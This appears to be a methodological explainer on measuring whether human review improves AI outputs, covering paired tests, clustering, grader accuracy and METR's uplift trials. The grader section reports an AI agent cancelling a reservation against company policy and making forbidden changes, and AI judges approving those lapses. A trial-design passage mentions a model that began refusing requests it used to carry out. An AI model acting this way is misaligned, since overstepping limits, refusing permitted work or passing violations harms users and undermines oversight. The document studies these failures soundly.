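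In the paired analysis, each output scores +1 if review fixed it, −1 if review spoiled it and 0 otherwise. The mean of these differences is 0.03 and their variance is 90/1,000 − 0.03², or 0.0891. The standard error is √(0.0891/1,000), or 0.94 points, and z is 3.2. The interval now runs from about 1.1 to 4.9 points. The outputs and the gain are the same, but the evidence that review helped is much stronger.

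*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document-classification dataset, calls an unpaired test on paired data invalid as well as less powerful. Such a test assumes that the two sets of scores are independent, which they are not.

An evaluator can use the same variance to work out how many outputs to collect. For an 80% chance of detecting a gain at the 5% significance level, the number is about 7.85 times the variance of the differences, divided by the square of the gain. Here that is about 780 outputs, compared with about 2,600 in each of two separate groups. Kotawala warns against taking the size of one group from a standard calculator and multiplying it by 1 − ρ. With three of the five tools and formulas Kotawala tried, this shortcut gives only half the number needed (515 instead of 1,028 in one example).

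### McNemar's test

McNemar's test uses only the 90 outputs whose verdict changed. If review had no net effect, each change would be equally likely to be a fix or a spoil, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is

(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10.

Its square root, 3.16, is almost the same as the z-score above. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time.

McNemar's test doesn't measure the size of the gain. If the same 60 fixes and 30 spoils came from 10,000 outputs instead of 1,000, the test result would be the same, but the gain would be 0.3 percentage points instead of 3. An evaluator should report both the test result and the gain.

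When few verdicts change, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a hypothetical example with 20 tasks, in which one method fixes 8 of another's errors and breaks 1 of its right answers. The chance that nine fair tosses split at least as unevenly as 8 to 1, in either direction, is 20/512, or 3.9%. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the exact calculation when fewer than 25 verdicts differ.

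The choice of test version rarely matters in larger samples. Kotawala simulated five versions with 500 questions each, and all had false-positive rates within about one percentage point of the intended 5%, though the exact version was slightly less likely to detect a real difference. If a conclusion does depend on the choice, it is too weak to act on. In one real comparison of two models, for example, the ordinary version gave a p-value of 4.9% and the exact version 5.4%, on opposite sides of the usual 5% threshold.

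Small samples also make confidence intervals unreliable. If a reviewer changes nothing in 30 outputs, every difference is 0 and so is the standard error, as if the evaluator were certain that review has no effect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and found that the usual intervals, including those for paired comparisons, were too narrow when samples were small. Resampling the data did not fix this. They recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from a broad range of possible success rates and narrow it as results come in.

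### When the error is a number

For numerical errors, such as the error in a cost estimate, an evaluator can analyse the before-and-after pairs in several ways. Suppose an AI's estimates are off by 20 on each of ten tasks. Review reduces the error by 1 on the first task, 2 on the second and so on up to 9 on the ninth, but raises it from 20 to 80 on the tenth.

- The *sign test* counts how many tasks improved and how many got worse, then applies the same coin-toss calculation as the exact McNemar test.
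- The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* ranks the changes by size and compares the ranks of the improvements, which add up to 45 here, with those of the harms, which add up to 10.
- The *analysis of log ratios* takes the logarithm of each relative error (the reviewed miss divided by the AI's), averages the logarithms, calculates a confidence interval and converts everything back into ratios. The average is then the geometric mean.
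- The *paired t-test* analyses the raw changes in the miss.

| Analysis | Result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Sign test | 9 of 10 tasks improved | Probability by chance 2% |
| Wilcoxon test | Improvements outrank harms, 45 to 10 | Probability by chance 8% |
| Log ratios | Typical error 13% lower | 42% lower to 31% higher |
| Paired t-test | Average miss up from 20 to 21.5 | 13 lower to 16 higher |

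Review reduced the error on nine of the ten tasks, but the average error rose because the error on the tenth grew by 60. The sign test ignores the size of every change. The Wilcoxon test ranks the changes by size, so it counts the harm on the tenth task as the largest, but it would give the same result if that error had grown by 10 instead of 60. The last row is the relevant one for an organisation where every unit of error matters, but its interval is too wide to tell from ten tasks whether review raises or lowers the average error.

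The Wilcoxon test treats a rise in grade from 2 to 3 as equal to a rise from 3 to 4, while the sign test uses only which version scored higher. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) uses the Wilcoxon test to compare the scores in matched AI and human reviews of the same conference papers. The sign test and the usual Wilcoxon test drop outputs whose score did not change, so the evaluator should report how many there were. If a reviewer improves 9 outputs and harms 1, the sign test gives the same result whether 990 other outputs were unchanged or none were.

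### Outputs that share a reviewer or a task family

The tests above assume that the outputs are independent. The manufacturer's forecasts described earlier were not, because the same planners adjusted the same products month after month.

If one reviewer habitually replaces a correct technical term with a wrong one, all the outputs that person reviews will be worse. Fifty outputs reviewed by one person are therefore weaker evidence about review in general than fifty outputs reviewed by fifty people. Outputs from one task family, such as summaries of the same long report, can also share errors. Statisticians call such groups clusters.

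*Clustered standard errors* are one remedy. For each reviewer j, add up the differences on all of that reviewer's outputs, after subtracting the overall average from each, to get a total Tⱼ. Then

SE = (1/n) × √(Σ Tⱼ²),

where n is the total number of outputs. If a reviewer's good and bad results are scattered at random, they mostly cancel and Tⱼ stays small. If a reviewer is consistently better or worse than average, they add up.

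If each reviewer handles m outputs, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where the ICC (intra-cluster correlation) is the share of the variance in the differences that lies between reviewers. Suppose 20 reviewers each handled 50 of the 1,000 outputs in the worked example, and the ICC is 0.05. The factor is then 3.45, so the standard error rises from 0.94 to 1.75 points and z falls from 3.2 to 1.7, which is no better than before pairing. The evaluator needs more reviewers. Giving the same 20 people more outputs would barely help, because even with unlimited outputs the standard error would stay at about 1.5 points.

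Real tests show effects of this size. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error of a model's score was three times the ordinary one. Clustering can matter just as much after pairing. Kotawala compared two models on questions from 14 subjects and found that detecting the gap between them would take 432 questions if the questions were independent, but 13,621 after allowing for clustering, because one model's lead came mostly from particular subjects.

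The *cluster bootstrap* reaches a similar result by simulation. A computer draws 20 reviewers at random from the original 20, allowing repeats. It takes all the outputs of each reviewer drawn and recalculates the gain. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the gains form the confidence interval. For the same reason, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases.

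*Mixed models* can handle several kinds of cluster at once. A simple version for review is

difference = average gain + reviewer's effect + task family's effect + remainder.

The software estimates how much reviewers and task families vary, and widens the interval accordingly. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) studied people editing abstracts without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them, and its model includes both the editor and the abstract.

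It is easy to specify a mixed model wrongly. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six AI models on 1,497 questions in 14 subjects. The first mixed model allowed for differences between subjects but not between questions, and gave a standard error of 0.0157, close to the unpaired figure. Adding a term for each question lowered it to 0.0130, close to the paired figure of 0.0128. But the second version still assumes that the gap between two AI models is the same in every subject, which Kotawala's example contradicts. A study of review would make the same mistake if it assumed that every reviewer helps equally. Fitting the mixed model to the differences, as above, avoids both errors.

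Free software such as *evalci* (2026) now does paired and clustered comparisons of AI test results, but it can't make up for having very few clusters. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors were also too small in small samples, and a study with four reviewers has only four reviewer clusters, however many outputs they checked. If those four will do all the organisation's reviewing, the evaluator can reasonably treat them as fixed and draw conclusions about them alone.

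### How far to trust the graders

Everything so far assumes that the grades are correct. Random grading mistakes make the measured gain noisier and smaller. If graders pass a share x of wrong outputs and fail a share y of right ones, at the same rates before and after review, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by 1 − x − y.

The loss can be large even when graders seem reliable. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on simulated workdays and used a language model to judge whether each agent had met specific requirements. Human reviewers who hadn't seen the judge's rulings agreed with 93.1% of them. But most of the requirements were met, and agreement was much worse on the failures. The paper's main judge passed 29.5% of the cases that a reviewer failed, and failed 3.3% of those that a reviewer passed. If the reviewers were right, 1 − x − y is 0.67,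 and a true gain of 3 points would look like 2.

The human reviewers were not a perfect standard either, since two of them working blind agreed with each other only 90.4% of the time. After they saw the judge's rulings, their agreement with the judge rose to 96.3%. Some of that rise may be legitimate, because the judge quoted its evidence and may have pointed out things they had missed. But they also seem to have deferred to it. Working blind, both reviewers disagreed with the judge on 20 rulings. After seeing its verdicts, they both disagreed on only 6, but the number returned to 20 after they discussed the cases with each other. An evaluator should therefore record each grader's verdict before showing them anyone else's.

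Graders should also score each output that reviewers left unchanged only once, and use that score for both versions. Otherwise, random grading errors can look like effects of review. Suppose reviewers left 700 of the 1,000 outputs in the worked example unchanged, and a grader gives the wrong verdict 5% of the time at random. Grading both copies of those 700 would produce about 66 false fixes and spoils, which would raise the standard error from 0.94 to about 1.25 points.

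A grading bias that favours one version is worse than random error, because collecting more outputs won't reduce it. Suppose review tidies the prose without correcting any answers, and graders pass 30% of the wrong drafts but 40% of the same answers after the tidying. If 200 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, review appears to raise the pass rate by 2 percentage points. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes an AI agent that cancelled a customer's reservation against company policy. The conversation was smooth and polite, and the AI judge passed it.

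Across 2,160 such conversations, Im's judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with a check of the final database only 56.2% of the time, so a grader's consistency doesn't prove that it is right. The judge passed at least 10 of the 11 cases in which human annotators confirmed that the agent had made a forbidden change.

Specific criteria help reviewers catch failures. Barres and colleagues also had five AI models judge whether the agent had handled each workday well, without giving them the list of requirements. Four of the five flagged only 22% to 38% of the runs that the main judge had failed. In 39% of the lapses they did not flag, the models described the act that broke the requirement and approved of it.

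Graders also need to see the evidence behind an output. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) copied correct records of AI agents working with patient files and put one clinical error in each copy. Each judge's score was the share of pairs in which it flagged only the faulty copy minus the share in which it flagged only the correct record, just as the worked example subtracts spoils from fixes. Judges who saw only the agent's final answer flagged 56% of the correct records and couldn't tell them from the faulty copies. When they also saw the agent's actions and the data it had received, they flagged about 7% of the correct records and scored 0.81 on errors that left the final answer unchanged.

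Ghafouri also included 60 records with harmless edits, such as a zero added to the end of a decimal. An evaluator can test the graders in a study of review in a similar way before relying on them. For written work, the evaluator could take drafts with known errors, improve only the style, and mix both versions in with the other work to be graded. If the polished copies score higher for correctness, part of the measured gain from review probably comes from better prose.

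## Randomised trials and uplift studies

Scoring an output before and after review shows what the reviewer changed, but only one of the two versions can go into use. To measure the effect of review on outcomes such as customer complaints or patients' health, an evaluator therefore has to compare reviewed outputs with different, unreviewed ones, and a randomised trial is the fairest way to do this. Most trials of people and AI, however, are uplift studies, which don't test review. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes these studies as measuring how far access to AI shifts people's performance on a task.

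That is the effect of adding AI to people, whereas the value of review is the effect of adding people to AI.

### Four conditions

Suppose a company answers customers' letters in four ways and grades the replies out of 100. A standard printed reply, with neither a person nor AI involved, scores 20. Staff working alone score 60, AI alone scores 75, and AI drafts that staff have checked score 80.

| Question | Contrast | Result |
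|---|---|---|
| Should staff who work unaided get AI? | Both − human alone | +20 |
| Should the company keep people to check the AI? | Both − AI alone | +5 |
| Should AI replace staff who work unaided? | AI alone − human alone | +15 |
| Are staff better than the printed reply? | Human alone − neither | +40 |
| Is unchecked AI better than the printed reply? | AI alone − neither | +55 |

An uplift study with two groups would measure the 20-point difference but not the 5-point one. With all four conditions, the company can also measure how much the work of staff and AI overlaps. Staff add 40 points to the printed reply but only 5 to the AI's draft, because the AI already does most of what they would have done.

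The conditions are harder to define than they appear in the table. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies and found that the studies vary widely in what the comparison group may use. Some allow only basic internet search, while others provide human experts or other software. "Human alone" therefore nearly always means a human with some older technology. "Both" also needs defining, because it can mean chatting with a model, as in Merali's experiment, or checking a finished draft.

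The AI can also change during a study. One interviewee described a model that kept the same name after an update but began refusing requests it had previously carried out. If such an update happens halfway through a three-month trial, the result is an average over two different systems.

### What to randomise

An evaluator can randomly assign individual AI outputs to review or no review, tasks to AI or no AI, or each person to a single condition. In a crossover trial, everyone works under both conditions in random order.

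| Unit | Statistical power | Risk of spillover | Who or what drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI output | High, because drafts are plentiful | Lessons from reviewed drafts may improve the unreviewed ones | Risky drafts, if staff pull them out of the unreviewed group |
| Task | High, because each person works in both conditions | Ideas from tasks with AI carry over to tasks without it | Tasks that people don't want to do without AI |
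| Person | Low, because people differ | Colleagues share AI output and tips | People who refuse to work without AI |
| Order in a crossover | High if the first period doesn't affect the second | Skills learned with AI persist after people lose it | People who had AI first and then have to give it up |

Randomising tasks within each person can give a study much more power than randomising people. Suppose 20 people each do 12 tasks, and 20% of the variance in their results comes from differences between people. If the evaluator randomises tasks within each person, those differences cancel, and the standard error of the effect is about 0.12 standard deviations. Randomising people instead doubles the standard error to 0.23, so the evaluator would need 80 people to match the precision of the first design.

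Randomising people is still sometimes the better choice, because what people learn from using AI can affect how they later work without it. Suppose a job in a crossover trial takes 40 minutes with AI and 60 without. People who use AI second have a measured saving of 20 minutes. But if those who use it first learn a shortcut and then need only 50 minutes without it, their measured saving is 10 minutes, and the average is 15.

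Paskov and colleagues distinguish spillover, where the benefits of AI spread indirectly through shared strategies or collaboration, from contamination, where people in the comparison group use the forbidden tools themselves. Both usually shrink the measured effect. If AI raises scores by 10 points and a fifth of the comparison group uses it, the measured gain will be 8 points. The interviewees' remedies included locked-down laptops, separate schedules for the two groups and an "amnesty" at the end, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. If teammates talk to each other all day, the evaluator may have to randomise whole teams, which reduces statistical power further.

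Participants will always know whether they are using AI, and their expectations may change how hard they work. Graders, however, need not know who had access to AI.

### METR's first developer trial

The best-known uplift study of software developers comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether AI was allowed.

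Becker and colleagues defined each task before the coin flip, so the work stayed fixed and they could measure the time it took. Other studies had counted lines of code or completed changes, which AI can increase by making code wordier or splitting one job into several. Developers earned $150 an hour and reported their own times. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. When AI was not allowed, they could still use search engines.

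The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had done so by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

Part of the explanation is that checking AI output takes time. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. On the tasks with labelled screen recordings, they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. They also knew their projects so well that they had little to learn from the AI.

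Several checks support the result. Developers used AI on only 3 of 54 recorded tasks where it was forbidden. They left 7 AI-forbidden tasks and 6 AI-allowed tasks unfinished, but the slowdown was still 21% among developers who finished everything. However, the study had only 16 developers. The reported interval uses tasks as the unit, and resampling developers as well as tasks widens it somewhat. Developers also chose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI, so they could have saved one kind for when they were tired.

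The trial had no AI-alone condition, so it couldn't measure what the developers added to the AI's work. But Becker and colleagues mention early evidence that agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution on some of the same projects, while leaving out required tests and documentation. If so, the developers were needed to make the AI's work acceptable, even though using AI slowed them down.

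### The second trial and the people who wouldn't join

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when AI tools had improved a great deal. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, call its data "an unreliable signal" of how much AI now helps. It had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these estimates:

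| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer intervals include zero, and METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were withholding some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

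Withholding tasks can bias the estimate. Suppose AI cuts the time by 10% on half of a developer's tasks and by 60% on the other half. The average proportional saving is 40%, since √(0.9 × 0.4) is 0.6. If the developer submits only the first half, the trial will find a saving of 10%, because the coin flip makes the comparison fair only for the tasks submitted.

When people abandon tasks after random assignment, the two groups of tasks are no longer alike. One developer in the second trial completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. Suppose AI makes no difference to speed, half the tasks take 2 hours and half take 10, and developers skip the long ones whenever they can't use AI. The average is then 6 hours with AI and 2 without, so AI appears to triple the time. Adjusting for the developers' forecasts would remove much of this bias, but not the part caused by difficulties they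 didn't foresee.

The times had also become harder to interpret. Developers often worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. Some reported that the quality of their finished code differed between conditions. Time is a good measure of productivity only if the work meets the same standard in both conditions.

METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound. This seems right, because refusals and withheld tasks both push the estimate towards zero, though nobody knows how far. The change from +19% to −18% is also poor evidence of how quickly the tools improved, because the second figure covers only ten of the original developers, who worked on different tasks for lower pay.

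### What METR proposed, and what it has done since

METR listed six other ways to study the question. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, so that fewer people refuse to join. It could give everyone the same fixed task, so developers would have no tasks to withhold. Randomising developers instead of tasks would also reduce withholding, but more people would refuse to join and the trial would have less statistical power. The other three options were records of how developers use AI, questionnaires, and tests of AI agents working alone, which would supply the AI-alone condition that both trials lacked.

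Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI had made them three times as fast. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, they gave median estimates of only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Gains in speed and value can differ because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher may build a data dashboard in a fraction of the usual time, but the time saved overstates the benefit if the dashboard hardly matters. Even the value estimates may be too high. METR checked public work by two respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions, and was confident that both had overstated it.

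METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used evidence from inside Anthropic. The company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Company data may avoid the problem of recruiting people to work without AI, but outsiders can't check a conclusion that rests on redacted evidence.

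METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) piloted the fixed-task design. Participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning AI models run faster. METR randomly gave each person one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

Everyone in that comparison had AI, which removed the main reason for refusing. *Cyborg evals*, a proposal for studies of this kind, argues that people have grown so used to AI that researchers can no longer measure their performance without it. Comparing an old AI with a new one is a practical solution, but the 1.8 measures only how much a better model benefits people who already use AI. It doesn't show how much AI helps compared with none, or how much the people added to either model.

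### Why researchers analyse time in logs

The 19% in the first trial comes from a regression on the logarithm of time:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε.

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, F is the developer's earlier forecast of the time without AI, and ε is everything else. Since a difference between logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, e^β is the ratio of time with AI to time without it. Here β is about 0.174, which gives a ratio of about 1.19.

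Logs also keep a few very long tasks from determining the result. The forecast F adjusts for difficulty. By chance, the tasks that allowed AI were a little harder. They were forecast to take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. Before adjustment, the tasks that allowed AI took 34% longer on average. Dividing 1.34 by 116/106 gives about 1.22, so the imbalance accounts for most of the gap between 34% and 19%.

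Average log time and total hours can point in opposite directions. Suppose we knew how long each of two tasks would take both ways:

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short task | 1 hour | 0.5 hours | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| Long task | 20 hours | 25 hours | 1.25 | +0.22 |
| Total hours | 21 | 25.5 | 1.21 | |
| Average log | | | 0.79 | −0.24 |

AI reduces the geometric mean of task times by 21% but increases the total time by 21%. The same dispute over whether to use the geometric mean arises when measuring errors. An employer who pays by the hour needs the total because it determines the wage bill.

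Becker and colleagues interpret e^β as a ratio of average times, but this requires the unexplained variation ε to have the same distribution with and without AI. AI could easily change that distribution by finishing some tasks at once and misleading people for hours on others. If log times are normally distributed and AI leaves their average unchanged but raises their standard deviation from 0.6 to 0.9, then β is 0, yet average hours are multiplied by e^((0.81 − 0.36)/2), a 25% increase. Trials should therefore also report total hours, as this one did.

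### Differences between tasks and developers

An average effect can hide large differences between tasks. In the first trial, AI did not slow developers down on the one-third of tasks where they had forecast the biggest savings, although their forecasts were too optimistic overall. Developers could apparently tell where AI would help most, which makes it more worrying that tasks were later withheld.

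The second trial's public data show a similar but weaker pattern. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found that AI cut task time by 6% across the whole sample. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. A mixed model estimated savings of up to 25% for individual developers.

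TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI would have helped them about as much as the most favourable cases in the data, which gave a saving of roughly 20%. TFD presents this as a rough attempt to see how much selection might matter, and the data can't support more than that because they contain nothing about the missing tasks. TFD also chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a larger difference, and gives no confidence intervals, so the gap between 5% and 12% may be partly noise.

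### Standards for trials, and an argument against them

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a common standard for these trials. Its 33 guidelines rest on five principles. The outcome should measure what the researchers say it measures, AI should be the cause of any difference, and the researchers should state which people and tasks the result applies to. The statistics should be strong enough to support the claim, and other people should be able to check the work.

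Some of the guidelines would change current practice considerably. For new claims about the effects of AI, the paper recommends a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. It suggests planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when there is no better guide. At the 0.005 threshold, a trial that randomises people would need about 590 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, compared with about 350 at 0.05. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had 110 participants. I calculate a p-value of about 0.03 for METR's first result from its interval, so that result would count as suggestive.

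Detecting a difference in effect between two equal groups takes about four times the sample needed to detect the overall effect, if the difference is as large as that effect. Each group has half the sample, so its estimate has twice the variance of the overall estimate, and subtracting one group's estimate from the other's doubles the variance again. Detecting a difference half as large takes 16 times the sample needed for the overall effect.

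Other guidelines take little effort to follow. Researchers should choose one main outcome before they start and record it in a dated public registration. Someone who tests eight unrelated outcomes at the 5% level has a 34% chance of finding at least one "effect" when none exists. Graders should not know which condition an output came from. The main analysis should follow the original assignment even if people ignored it, which is called intention-to-treat analysis. In METR's first trial, developers used no AI on about 16% of the recorded tasks that allowed it. Dropping those tasks would have made the two groups of tasks less comparable, because developers chose which ones to do without AI.

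The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following its guidelines improves research, and that some teams will find them demanding. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) at Los Alamos National Laboratory reject formal hypothesis testing for uplift studies. They asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make harmless bacteria produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI completed the three-day procedure, compared with one of the five without. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would arise by chance about half the time.

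Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that a single test is of little use because people's aptitude and motivation vary too much and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record the number and type of mistakes at each stage, which can reveal problems that a pass rate would miss. In their early sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none.

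Their argument is convincing for a ten-person pilot meant to discover how AI helps or misleads beginners. But variation between people is a reason to recruit more of them, and a detailed description can't show whether the red buttons did more harm than the good advice did good. The researchers say that regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer from such studies, but an organisation deciding whether to keep its reviewers does. It can get that answer and a detailed description from the same study. METR labelled 143 hours of screen recordings alongside its trial, and the guidelines themselves recommend recordings and interviews.

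### A trial of review itself

Testing review is in one way easier than testing uplift, because AI drafts can't refuse to take part. A trial could work like this:

1. Register the main outcome, the task types, the number of drafts and the analysis. The outcome might be the share of letters with a serious error, according to graders who don't know which letters a person reviewed.
2. Keep the AI model and its instructions fixed for the whole trial.
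3. Have the AI write and save every draft before assigning any of them.
4. Within each task type, let a computer assign half of the drafts to review and half to no review.
5. Give reviewers their normal workload. If half of the drafts skip review and the same staff check the rest, each draft gets twice the usual attention.
6. Follow every draft to the end, and analyse it in its assigned group even if the reviewer forgot to open it.

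Registering the outcome is especially important here because the choice of error measure alone can reverse the conclusion about whether review helps. The evaluator can also grade all the saved drafts and adjust for those grades, much as METR adjusted for forecasts.

The main ethical difficulty is that some people will receive unreviewed work. Where an error could do serious harm, the evaluator can hold back the unreviewed drafts and have graders score them instead. But the trial then loses its advantage over before-and-after scoring, which would need fewer drafts. Randomising is most useful for low-risk work, where the organisation can release both reviewed and unreviewed versions and compare the outcomes.

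Spillover is still possible. If reviewers notice a recurring mistake and someone changes the AI's instructions, the unreviewed drafts improve too, so review appears less useful than it is. Colleagues who know that a letter has skipped review may also check it themselves.

Suppose a company runs this trial on 1,600 letters, with these results:

| Task type | Serious errors without review | Serious errors with review | Reduction in points (95% confidence interval) |
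|---|---|---|---|
| Routine letters | 30 of 600 (5%) | 24 of 600 (4%) | 1 (−1.3 to 3.3) |
| Complex letters | 60 of 200 (30%) | 36 of 200 (18%) | 12 (3.7 to 20.3) |
| All letters | 90 of 800 (11.3%) | 60 of 800 (7.5%) | 3.8 (1.0 to 6.5) |

The bottom row shows that review helped overall, but nearly all of the evidence comes from the complex letters. The reduction for complex letters was 11 points larger than for routine letters, with an interval from about 2 to 20, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. For routine letters, the results are consistent with either a small benefit or a small harm. The company would need about 6,700 routine letters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point reduction.

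## Which outputs to review, and at what cost

Most organisations don't have enough staff to review every output, so they send some to a person, usually the ones that look risky, and release the rest. This is sensible, but it means they can't reliably measure whether review works by comparing reviewed and unreviewed outputs in their own records, which is the most obvious method.

### Why company records mislead

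Suppose staff at an insurer skim 1,000 AI-written letters and send the 200 that look odd to a reviewer, who fixes half of the errors in them.

| | Errors in the AI's drafts | Errors in the letters sent out |
|---|---|---|
| 200 reviewed letters | 80 (40%) | 40 (20%) |
| 800 unreviewed letters | 40 (5%) | 40 (5%) |

As in the Simpson's paradox example, reviewers got the harder cases, so reviewed letters are four times as likely to be wrong as unreviewed ones, even though review halved their errors. Standardising by type of letter may not correct for this, because staff chose which letters to review on hunches that nobody wrote down.

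Choosing outputs for review because they scored badly creates the opposite illusion, making review look effective even when it changes nothing. Suppose an automatic checker looks at 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are right and 100 wrong. It flags 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, so 170 go to a reviewer, who changes nothing. If the checker runs again on those 170 and its mistakes are independent of the first run, it flags only 73. Review seems to have fixed the other 97, or 57% of the outputs reviewed.

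This is regression to the mean. Outputs get bad scores partly because they are bad and partly because of bad luck, and the bad luck mostly doesn't repeat. Nobody rechecks the 830 outputs that passed the first time. If someone did, 97 of them would fail, and the overall pass rate would still be 83%.

The remedy is to review a random sample as well, whatever the scores, and have fresh graders compare the drafts with the reviewed versions. The sample also helps estimate how many errors the selection misses. If the insurer checks 100 of its 800 unreviewed letters at random and finds 5 wrong, it can estimate that about 40 of the 800 are wrong, though the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13 to 90. To measure the effect of review on the outputs that failed the checker, the organisation can hold back a random half of them from review and then rescore both halves. Chance will raise both halves'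 scores equally on average, so the difference between them estimates that effect.

US states already audit a random sample of cases in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps poor households buy food. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes how state auditors draw cases every month, re-examine the files and interview the recipients again. Because the sample is random, a state can still estimate its overall error rate when it also uses risk scores to choose cases for checking.

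### Upwork's second attempts

A study by Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, had this selection problem. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave 322 real jobs to simple AI agents built on three models from 2025. Expert freelancers graded each result against 5 to 20 criteria, and a job counted as complete only if the result met every critical and important one. When a job failed, the agent could try again with the expert's feedback on each criterion.

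| Model | Complete at first attempt | Complete after one round of feedback | Gain in points | Relative gain | Retried jobs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 11.5 | 29% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 12.4 | 63% | 18% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 14.0 | 71% | 19% |

Only failed jobs got a second attempt, so feedback had no chance to spoil good work and the completion rate could not fall. Some jobs would also have passed on a second try without any feedback, and Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this. They also did not measure how often two graders agree, so some of the jobs that passed on the second attempt may have failed the first time because of a harsh grader. Giving a random half of the failed jobs a second attempt without feedback would have separated the expert's contribution from the effect of trying again.

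The results for individual kinds of work are even less certain. Claude's completion rate in data science rose from 64% to 93%, but that is an increase of only four jobs out of 14.

The jobs were simple and fixed-price, and the agents had no web access. The experts all had perfect satisfaction scores on the platform, so ordinary reviewers might have helped less. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* reports that runs with human guidance took 14.5 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for the AI alone, and argues that companies should count expert review as a production cost.

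### Net value and where to stop

The net value of reviewing one output is

net value = (reduction in expected loss) − (review time × wage) − (cost of delay).

Suppose an error costs $100, the AI errs 8% of the time, and the reviewer repairs 60% of errors and spoils 1% of correct outputs. Repairs save 0.08 × 0.6 × $100, or $4.80 per output, and spoiled outputs cost 0.92 × 0.01 × $100, or $0.92, so expected loss falls by $3.88. If a review takes three minutes at $30 an hour, or $1.50, and the delay costs $0.40, the net value of reviewing an output is $1.98.

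The wage should include everything an hour of the reviewer's time costs the organisation. The delay includes the time an output waits in the queue, so a five-minute check of a SNAP application could leave a family waiting days for food money if the reviewers have a backlog.

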